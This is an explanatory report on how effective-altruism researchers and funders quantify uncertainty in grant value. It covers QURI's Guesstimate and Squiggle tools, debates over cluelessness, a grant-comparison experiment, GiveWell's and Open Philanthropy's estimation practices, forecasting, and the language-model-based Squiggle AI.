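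DiGiovanni rejects the objection that unknown effects are as likely to be good as bad and so cancel out, because not knowing whether unknown effects are good or bad overall is different from knowing that they balance. Past discoveries have also reversed the apparent value of well-meant work. Telling people that farmed animals are intelligent might increase suffering if they respond by eating a larger number of smaller animals. Early warnings about the dangers of AGI may have helped inspire the companies that are now trying to build it. Everyday choices, such as eating a sandwich, are safer because we understand them and have made them many times without disaster. DiGiovanni accepts that other values, such as honesty and compassion, can still guide us.

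*Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness* objects that even if a question is very difficult, someone may eventually be able to form a reasonable judgment about it. That is a good reason not to treat cluelessness as permanent. But DiGiovanni's argument is about what we can justify now, and it applies even to the decision to do more research.

In August 2026 the EA Forum held a competition for critiques of the argument, which drew 76 essays. The philosopher Elliott Thornley won first place, according to Aldred and Tremlett (2026), in *Results*. Thornley accepts that our evidence may fit many different probability distributions, and assumes that we should prefer one option to another if it has a higher expected value under all of them. An invented example with two distributions shows how this challenges DiGiovanni's conclusion:

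| Option | Expected value if lab work helps | Expected value if campaigning helps |
|---|---|---|
| Work at a relatively responsible AI lab | 10 | −10 |
| Campaign for a pause in AI development | −10 | 10 |
| A third option | −1 | −1 |
| Toss a coin between the lab and the campaign | 0 | 0 |

The coin toss beats the third option in both columns, though neither the lab nor the campaign does. We are therefore justified in preferring the coin toss to the third option, so DiGiovanni's conclusion is too strong. Thornley suggests ruling out options that are not the best under any distribution, such as the third one, and choosing an option that is uniquely best under at least one distribution.

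The lab and the campaign both meet that standard, so it doesn't help someone choose between them. One of the judges made a similar point in *Results*, arguing that an action that is best under one distribution may be terrible under another, so being best under one is very weak support. The judges, who included DiGiovanni, said that none of the winning essays had significantly changed their minds.

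Magnus Vinding, who shared second place, proposed that preferences should come in degrees. One of Vinding's measures divides the difference between the midpoints of two intervals by the sum of their half-widths. If one grant's value runs from −20 to 100 and another's from −40 to 40, the first is better to a degree of 40/100, or 0.4. But if the first interval started at −100, its midpoint would be zero and the preference would disappear. A judge objected that the ends of such intervals are hopelessly fuzzy in practice, so we may not even be able to say to what degree one action is better.

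Sempere argued during the EA Forum's *Cluelessness Critiques Week* (2026) that people can compare two options directly even when the expected value of each is undefined. This is clearly possible in some cases, such as when the options are identical except that one has an added benefit, but it is harder when they could affect the far future in different ways. DiGiovanni replies to arguments of this kind that we cannot simply perceive which option is better overall, because that depends on the consequences we are struggling to weigh.

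### Comparing nine AI safety grants directly

QURI had already tested direct comparisons on real grants. In the 2022 experiment that also produced the GovAI estimate, Sempere asked six researchers to compare the nine AI safety grants of more than $10,000 that Open Philanthropy made in 2018. The researchers, who included Gooen, were friends or colleagues with some knowledge of AI safety. Sempere asked them how much more valuable one grant had turned out to be than another, counting only the difference the money made.

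The researchers used two methods. In the first, they compared pairs of grants in an app, estimating how many times more valuable one was than the other, and the app combined their estimates into a single scale. In the second, they sorted the grants into categories, compared each grant with a reference grant in its category, and compared the reference grants with one year of work by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. One participant guessed that a year of Christiano's work reduces existential risk by 0.03%.

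Five researchers completed both methods, which gave 45 pairs of 90% intervals, each pair from one person estimating the value of one grant. In 19 of those pairs (42%), the two intervals did not overlap. The number of mismatches per researcher ranged from one to six out of nine. When two intervals don't overlap, at least one must miss the true value, so if each interval had a 90% chance of containing it, mismatches would occur at most 20% of the time on average. The intervals were therefore much too narrow with at least one of the methods. Sempere also thought the estimates were too narrow, and suggested that some people may have given ranges for a grant's expected value instead of its actual value.

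This is also a form of structural uncertainty. Asking the question differently often moved the answer outside the range meant to express the researcher's uncertainty, and a simulation using only one method's ranges would not have shown this.

About a month later, the researchers discussed the grants for an hour and then divided roughly 100 units of value among them. This time their estimates mostly agreed. For the grant to GovAI, all six ranges included the values from 48 to 54, although overlap is easy when one of the ranges runs from 0.1 to 1,000. Sempere considers the agreement a weak positive sign of accuracy, because people may converge by sharing knowledge or by giving in to social pressure. Sempere had also given them a briefing that contained some personal opinions. A second group working independently would be a better test.

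The exercise took 2.6 to 4.9 hours per grant, including the organiser's time. Sempere thought practice might reduce this to one hour, and that one or two full-time staff could evaluate every grant in effective altruism at the existing rate. For important decisions, however, Sempere recommended modelling how a project is supposed to work, as in the GovAI estimate.

### Relative value functions

Gooen still thought relative values were useful for storing estimates, however people arrive at them. A relative value function takes any two items and returns a probability distribution for how many times more valuable one is than the other. An evaluator can write the function in Squiggle and use it to compare, for example, a research paper with a grant without first converting both to years of healthy life.

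Storing ratios preserves information that separate estimates lose. Suppose the values of two grants both depend on the same unknown, such as the size of the future population. The first could be worth anywhere from 1 to 100 units, and the second is always worth exactly twice as much, so its range is 2 to 200. Someone who has only the two ranges and treats them as independent lognormals will calculate that the second grant is worth between 0.08 and 52 times as much as the first. A relative value function can return the correct ratio, 2. Gooen argues that lists in a single unit almost never record correlations like this.

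Gooen also suggested that ratios may stay the same when what we care about changes. If someone switches from measuring value in years of healthy life to measuring it in fractions of humanity's future, every figure has to change, but the ratios might not. A ratio stays the same if the change multiplies both values by the same factor. For example, if the future turns out to be twice as valuable as we thought, two grants that reduce extinction risk both double in value, so their ratio doesn't change. But the ratio of either grant to a malaria charity roughly doubles, so stored ratios are least reliable for comparisons between causes.

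Ratios from separate questions can also contradict each other. A commenter gave the example of someone who says that an apple and a banana are each worth five cherries, but also that an apple is worth two bananas. Gooen replied that software can easily keep a table consistent. Calculating every ratio from the same underlying values does this, but it also hides the kind of disagreement that Sempere's experiment exposed, from which people can learn that one of their answers is wrong.

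Ratios are also difficult to use for grants that might do harm. When a grant's value could be positive or negative, its ratio to another grant can change sign, and if the grant used for comparison is worth almost nothing, the ratio becomes enormous. Sempere ran into a related problem in the experiment, because the geometric mean used to combine estimates doesn't work with negative numbers. A relative value function also can't account for a factor the evaluator has forgotten. If the evaluator overlooks the chance that a safety grant will speed up AI development, every ratio involving that grant will be wrong.

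### Can people overrule a bad model?

Gavin Leech, one of the six researchers, had responded to Sempere's five-step plan with a more practical worry, that people are bad at overruling a poor model even when their intuition was better to begin with. Intuition is useful here because it takes into account everything a person knows, while a formal model includes only some of it. Leech also expected an honest estimate of a project's long-term value to span at least seven orders of magnitude and include some negative values. Faced with many such estimates, most people would compare only the means.

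Leech was especially worried about "inverters", considerations that keep reversing the sign of an evaluation, with no reason to think they will stop coming. Sempere replied that people who don't quantify face the same problem, and that quantification only makes it more visible. Sempere also thought better evaluation could at least rule out obvious dead ends. Open Philanthropy spent more than $130 million over six years on criminal justice reform, then spun off the programme partly because it expected GiveWell's charities to do more good per dollar. Sempere was confident that any decent forecasting or evaluation system would have predicted this.

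Sempere conceded more to the worry about overruling models. He said grantmakers would need the skill to combine flawed models with their own intuitions, and that without it the situation would be "pretty hopeless". A decision made without numbers can be just as mistaken, but the grantmaker then has no precise figure to defer to. Sempere himself, for example, accepted a figure for GovAI that was ten times too high.

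## What QURI's tools changed in grantmaking and forecasting

Plenty of evidence shows that researchers and hobbyists in effective altruism used QURI's tools. Some evidence suggests that funders now express their uncertainty in numbers more often, though mostly with other software. But it is hard to find a grant that a funder publicly says it made or refused because of a Guesstimate or Squiggle model.

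### How charity evaluators handled uncertainty before Squiggle

Around 2017, Hurford, Mecrow and Beard surveyed how organisations in effective altruism dealt with uncertainty in their cost-effectiveness estimates. GiveWell tended to publish a best guess, explain its doubts in words, and warn readers not to take the number literally. It had reason to be wary, because in 2011 it had found five errors in another organisation's estimate for deworming that together made the figure wrong by a factor of 100. Estimates given as ranges could also be unreliable. VillageReach, GiveWell's top charity from 2009 to 2011, had an estimated cost of $200 to $1,000 per life saved, but a later analysis found that the original review had overlooked a lot of missing data.

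Animal Charity Evaluators, which assesses charities for animals, preferred to publish ranges and used Guesstimate to calculate them. Its estimate for Mercy for Animals ranged from −4 to 20 years of suffering averted per dollar, so readers could see that the charity's work might do harm. The estimate could affect at most three of the evaluator's seven criteria for judging a charity.

The same evaluator also had spreadsheets that calculated pessimistic, realistic and optimistic results. Guesstimate's blog argued that this method makes the range too wide. If a model multiplies four independent inputs, each with a 90% interval from 1 to 10, the method gives a range of 1 to 10,000. Because independent errors partly cancel, a simulation with lognormal inputs gives a 90% interval of only 10 to 1,000.

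Guesstimate made this calculation about as easy as filling in a spreadsheet. In Squiggle, users can also define a function once, reuse it for many countries or age groups, and do further calculations with the resulting distributions. This suits larger models, but users have to write code.

### Translating GiveWell's models into Squiggle

The best-documented use of Squiggle is an entry to GiveWell's 2022 contest for criticism of its work. Nolan, Rokebrand and Rao spent about 300 hours translating GiveWell's models of five charities into Squiggle. Sam Nolan, who had also worked on Squiggle itself, had already spent about 40 hours on the model of GiveDirectly, which gives cash to people in poverty. *Quantifying Uncertainty in GiveWell’s GiveDirectly Cost-Effectiveness Analysis* describes that earlier work. The other four charities provide malaria nets, malaria medicine, vitamin A supplements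 and incentives for vaccinating infants.

The team rebuilt each spreadsheet's calculation in code and replaced its single numbers with distributions, keeping GiveWell's figures as the means. They based the width of some distributions on confidence intervals in published studies and chose others arbitrarily, such as 10% either side of the mean for some inputs to the malaria net model. They then ran simulations to get a distribution for each charity's cost-effectiveness, which they published as a chart.

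The charts did not overturn GiveWell's conclusions, and a donor who wanted the highest expected value had no reason to give differently. Helen Keller International, the vitamin A charity, had the highest mean cost-effectiveness, and GiveWell's other top charities were still at least ten times as cost-effective as GiveDirectly.

Nolan and colleagues argued that the distributions were more useful for deciding what to research. Suppose charity A certainly does 10 units of good per dollar, while charity B is equally likely to do 0 or 18. Without research, a donor should choose A and get 10. A donor who could learn the truth about B would get 18 from B half the time and 10 from A otherwise, for an average of 14. The information is therefore worth 4 units per dollar, and the donor could spend up to 4/14 of the budget on it, or about 29%, before the research cost more than it was worth.

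For the real charities, Squiggle drew a value for each one in each of many rounds and recorded the highest value in that round. These highest values averaged about 0.069 units per dollar, compared with about 0.061 for the charity with the best mean. One unit is as good as doubling one person's consumption for a year. On these figures, GiveWell should spend at most 11.3% of its budget on removing all uncertainty about the five charities. Since no research is perfect, the team suggested a tenth of that, or 1.13%, following a rule of thumb from the consultant Douglas Hubbard.

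The team also tried the method on a charity outside GiveWell's list, the Catherine Hamlin Fistula Foundation, which treats and helps prevent a serious childbirth injury. Hannah Rokebrand built a rough model in three days. Its mean was 0.057, slightly below the best of the top charities, but the limit on research spending was 17%, higher than for all five top charities together. This was because the estimate was so uncertain that the foundation had a good chance of being the best option. The most useful things to find out were how many midwives it trains each year and how much of their careers they spend working elsewhere.

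These percentages depend heavily on the widths of the distributions, many of which were guesses. Widening a range usually makes research look more valuable, even though nobody has learned anything. The team also acknowledged that it had not adjusted its estimates towards a prior. This matters a lot for a three-day model, because the adjustment would probably lower the mean and narrow the range, leaving less reason to investigate.

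Other flaws could push the results in either direction. The team admitted to an "aesthetic bias": when a model gave very long tails or a significant chance of harm, they assumed they had made a mistake and "fixed" it. This probably made some ranges too narrow. The five models also did not share inputs, so in a single run, a child's life could be assigned a higher value for one charity than for another. The team thought this might have inflated its estimates of the value of research. Squiggle can handle shared inputs, but the team had already run into performance problems with the separate models.

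### What GiveWell did next

GiveWell thanked all three entrants by name in its December 2023 response to the criticism. It had considered using distributions before, but doubted that the added information would justify the extra time and complexity. It now planned to give 25th and 75th percentiles for the key inputs to its models, and to run simple simulations for some programmes, such as its top charities. Staff would choose the percentiles by judgment, because a trial's confidence interval doesn't account for other doubts, such as whether the study was well designed.

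GiveWell expected the percentiles to show readers what it meant by phrases like "particularly uncertain", and to help staff see which inputs needed more research. It also hoped they would prompt staff to check whether a best guess was really a mean. But it kept its spreadsheets, because people who don't program can read them and spot mistakes. It did not expect its grants to change much, since it would still rank programmes by its best guesses.

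GiveWell has carried out at least part of this plan. Its *Malaria Consortium — ITN Campaign in Ondo State, Nigeria, 2025* describes a grant for a mosquito net campaign costing about $17.9 million. The best guess for the cost per child reached is $29.41, with 25th and 75th percentiles of $25.00 and $38.24. At the lower cost, the grant would be 20 times as cost-effective as GiveWell's benchmark, and at the higher cost, 13 times. This range reflects uncertainty in only one input. A simulation would show the combined uncertainty from all the inputs, but there is less public evidence that GiveWell routinely runs simulations.

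GiveWell's general approach has changed little. It describes cost-effectiveness estimates as the most important input to its recommendations, but also as "extremely rough" and never the sole basis for a grant (GiveWell, 2026). It uses them mainly to decide whether a programme clears a minimum standard, which has been six times GiveWell's benchmark since May 2026.

After new research, GiveWell thinks GiveDirectly's main programme is three to four times as cost-effective as it used to believe. Nolan and colleagues had described the earlier estimate as comparatively certain. In GiveWell's *Looking Back to Give Better* (2026), staff discuss another programme that turned out to be about twice as cost-effective as expected, and one of them concludes that estimates made at the time of a grant are "pretty noisy".

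GiveWell has also begun to pay for more research of its own. Its *Investing in Information for Greater Future Impact* (2026) describes a survey that reduced uncertainty about a programme and informed the decision to renew its funding. Nolan and colleagues wanted this kind of spending, but there is no evidence that their analysis prompted it, and an evaluator can notice that it lacks important data without running a simulation.

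### Explicit estimates at other funders

Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in late 2025, makes explicit estimates for many of its grants in global health and wellbeing. Its *How we use back-of-the-envelope calculations in our grantmaking* explains that grants in most of these areas have to return slightly over 2,000 times their cost. A return of 2,000 means each dollar does as much good as giving $2,000 to someone who earns $50,000 a year.

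One example is a trial of a cheap cholesterol drug as an extra treatment for tuberculosis. Staff estimated that a successful drug would prevent about 19,900 deaths a year, a benefit they valued at $54 billion, and that the grant would bring this benefit forward by one year. Multiplying the $54 billion by a 40% chance of success and dividing by $7 million in total costs gives a return of about $3,000 in benefits per dollar spent.

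More than a year later, staff thought they should have put the chance of success closer to 30%, the speed-up closer to three years, and the wait for widespread use at 18 years instead of eight. If tuberculosis cases keep falling by 2% a year, as the original estimate assumed, these changes raise the estimated return to about 5,700. The grant still meets the funding bar, but only because the largest revision, a tripling of the speed-up, happened to raise the estimated return.

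Open Philanthropy usually explores uncertainty by trying optimistic and pessimistic inputs. For a grant to develop a cheaper way of detecting lead in paint, it estimated a return of about 6,500, which stayed above 2,000 when any one input was set to its pessimistic value. But the return falls to about 650 when five inputs are set to their pessimistic values together: the chance of success, the share of countries adopting the method, its effects on large and small paint producers, and the share of the credit due to its development. All five are unlikely to turn out this badly at once, and a simulation could estimate how often the return would fall below the bar.

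Open Philanthropy runs simulations "in rare cases" and mentions Carlo, not Guesstimate or Squiggle, as a tool for them. The announcement *New probabilistic simulation tool* demonstrates Carlo's predecessor by turning an existing GiveWell spreadsheet of more than 100 rows into a simulation. This suits funders who already work in spreadsheets and do not want to rebuild their models in a new language.

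There is much less public evidence about grants to reduce risks from AI. Hickman (2025) notes in *Guide to Back-of-the-Envelope Calculations for Global Health and Wellbeing* that rough estimates are especially common in Coefficient's global health and wellbeing work. Coefficient also had a cause prioritisation team for global catastrophic risks, which include AI and pandemics. Gooen reported hearing that Coefficient had dissolved the team in mid-2025 and moved most of its members to other teams.

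The team's former leader confirmed this in a reply. Despite its name, the team had mostly supported projects for the grantmaking teams and tried to improve how they evaluated grants. Those teams had more expertise and better contacts, and quantitative models had been more useful in global health. Coefficient's leadership decided that the team was not on track to answer its most important questions, and was considering alternatives. Gooen was "a bit sad" about the closure and took it as some evidence that ambitious work on comparing these risks had become harder. But the closure does not show that the remaining grantmakers stopped making estimates.

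At a smaller fund that gave mostly to work on AI risk, one manager guessed that colleagues made explicit calculations for 5% to 20% of grants. Each manager decided whether to make one, and those who handled many similar grants might not repeat it each time. EA Funds is now closing its Long-Term Future Fund, which once supported QURI, and launching a Transformative AI Fund that aims to give early, move quickly and tolerate failure. The new fund's managers may have little time for detailed models, though quick Fermi estimates would fit that approach.

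Sempere's critical review of Open Philanthropy's criminal justice reform programme appeared in June 2022, after the funder had spun the programme off, so the review cannot have caused that decision. It drew 97 comments, according to the EA Forum's topic page, *Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute*, but it is not clear that any funder later acted differently because of it.

### Forecasting

Metaforecast, which QURI introduced in March 2021, was a search engine for predictions. It gathered probabilities from forecasting platforms and prediction markets so that users could search them in one place. A late 2022 update added charts and a way for other software to retrieve the data. The site helped people find forecasts, but it has not worked for some time. QURI is now formally closing it, along with Foretold, another of its early projects.

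There is little evidence that forecasters use Squiggle. QURI ran contests to encourage people to try it, including a $1,000 challenge in August 2022 and a $5,000 challenge the next month to quantify the impact of careers recommended by the advice organisation 80,000 Hours. In 2024, Gooen proposed that forecasters could submit functions that generate many predictions, instead of one number at a time. These projects show that QURI and its followers were interested in the idea, but not that forecasting platforms or professional forecasters adopted it.

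Funders do use forecasting in other ways. Coefficient Giving says its grantmakers often predict the outcomes of their grants and check the results, to test and improve their judgment. Such predictions are easier to learn from than estimates of a grant's value. A grantmaker can find out whether an AI safety group hired three researchers by the end of the year, but not how much those researchers reduced the risk of extinction.

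Coefficient Giving once had a separate fund for forecasting, which supported platforms, research and tournaments. In February 2026, it updated its *Request for Proposals* for projects that use AI to improve forecasting and reasoning, announcing that it was winding down the fund and expected to support fewer of these projects than planned. The fund became inactive on 30 March, although Coefficient still makes important forecasting grants through its other programmes.

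### Letting a language model write the estimate

QURI had found that even highly skilled experts struggled with the programming its tools required and often made mistakes in their models. In January 2025 it released Squiggle AI. A user asks a question in ordinary English, and a language model writes the Squiggle code. The software gives the language model about 20,000 tokens (word fragments) of information about Squiggle, then runs the code it produces. If the code fails, the language model tries to fix it. The language model can then revise the estimates and add explanations as many times as the user asks.

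At its release, Squiggle AI used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 Anthropic model that newer ones have since far surpassed. A typical request took between 20 seconds and three minutes, cost $0.10 to $0.35, and produced 100 to 200 lines of code. Gooen, its main user, said the time he needed to create a model had fallen from two or three hours to between 10 and 30 minutes, though this is one developer's experience of his own tool. Over several months, 30 people outside the team had made 168 requests. The roughly 20 people who had attended workshops strongly preferred Squiggle AI to writing the code themselves.

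QURI had no quantitative measure of the estimates' quality, partly because nobody knows the true cost-effectiveness of most projects. It warned that the results were often highly overconfident, left out important considerations, and could vary greatly between runs. Users could generate two to four models for each question and compare them, but models that leave out the same consideration may agree and still be wrong.

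A commenter asked about the European rule that bottle caps must stay attached to plastic bottles. Squiggle AI put the cost at about €5.1 billion and the benefit at between 30 and 3,000 years of healthy life. Gooen thought this was a reasonable first pass but considered the benefit range wildly overconfident if it was meant to include sea life. The language model had estimated the benefit directly, without breaking it into parts. Automatic code repairs cannot catch this kind of problem, because a program with a bad assumption can still run without errors.

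Gooen's later projects relied on language models even more. RoastMyPost, released in December 2025, uses them to evaluate blog posts. Foresight Institute's *Ozzie Gooen* describes a 2026 project to have language models evaluate documents about strategy and priorities for protecting the long-term future. His main project at the time was LongtermWiki, a database of organisations, debates and track records in AI safety. Language models write all of it, so it can supply far more numbers than a small team could produce by hand. Gooen warned, however, that a percentage or grade without a citation may well be a guess by Claude.

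Before leaving QURI in 2026, Gooen felt constrained by the cost of computing power and increasingly worried that advanced AI might arrive soon. Money was also hard to raise, since most funders in effective altruism now concentrate on areas such as technical AI safety and biosecurity. He had considered turning Guesstimate or Squiggle into a business, but the market was small, and he doubted that Squiggle offered large companies enough as language models became more powerful.

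QURI has enough money to maintain its main tools for at least four years. It says that "impactful researchers" still use Guesstimate and Squiggle, but does not say how many do or what they have decided as a result.
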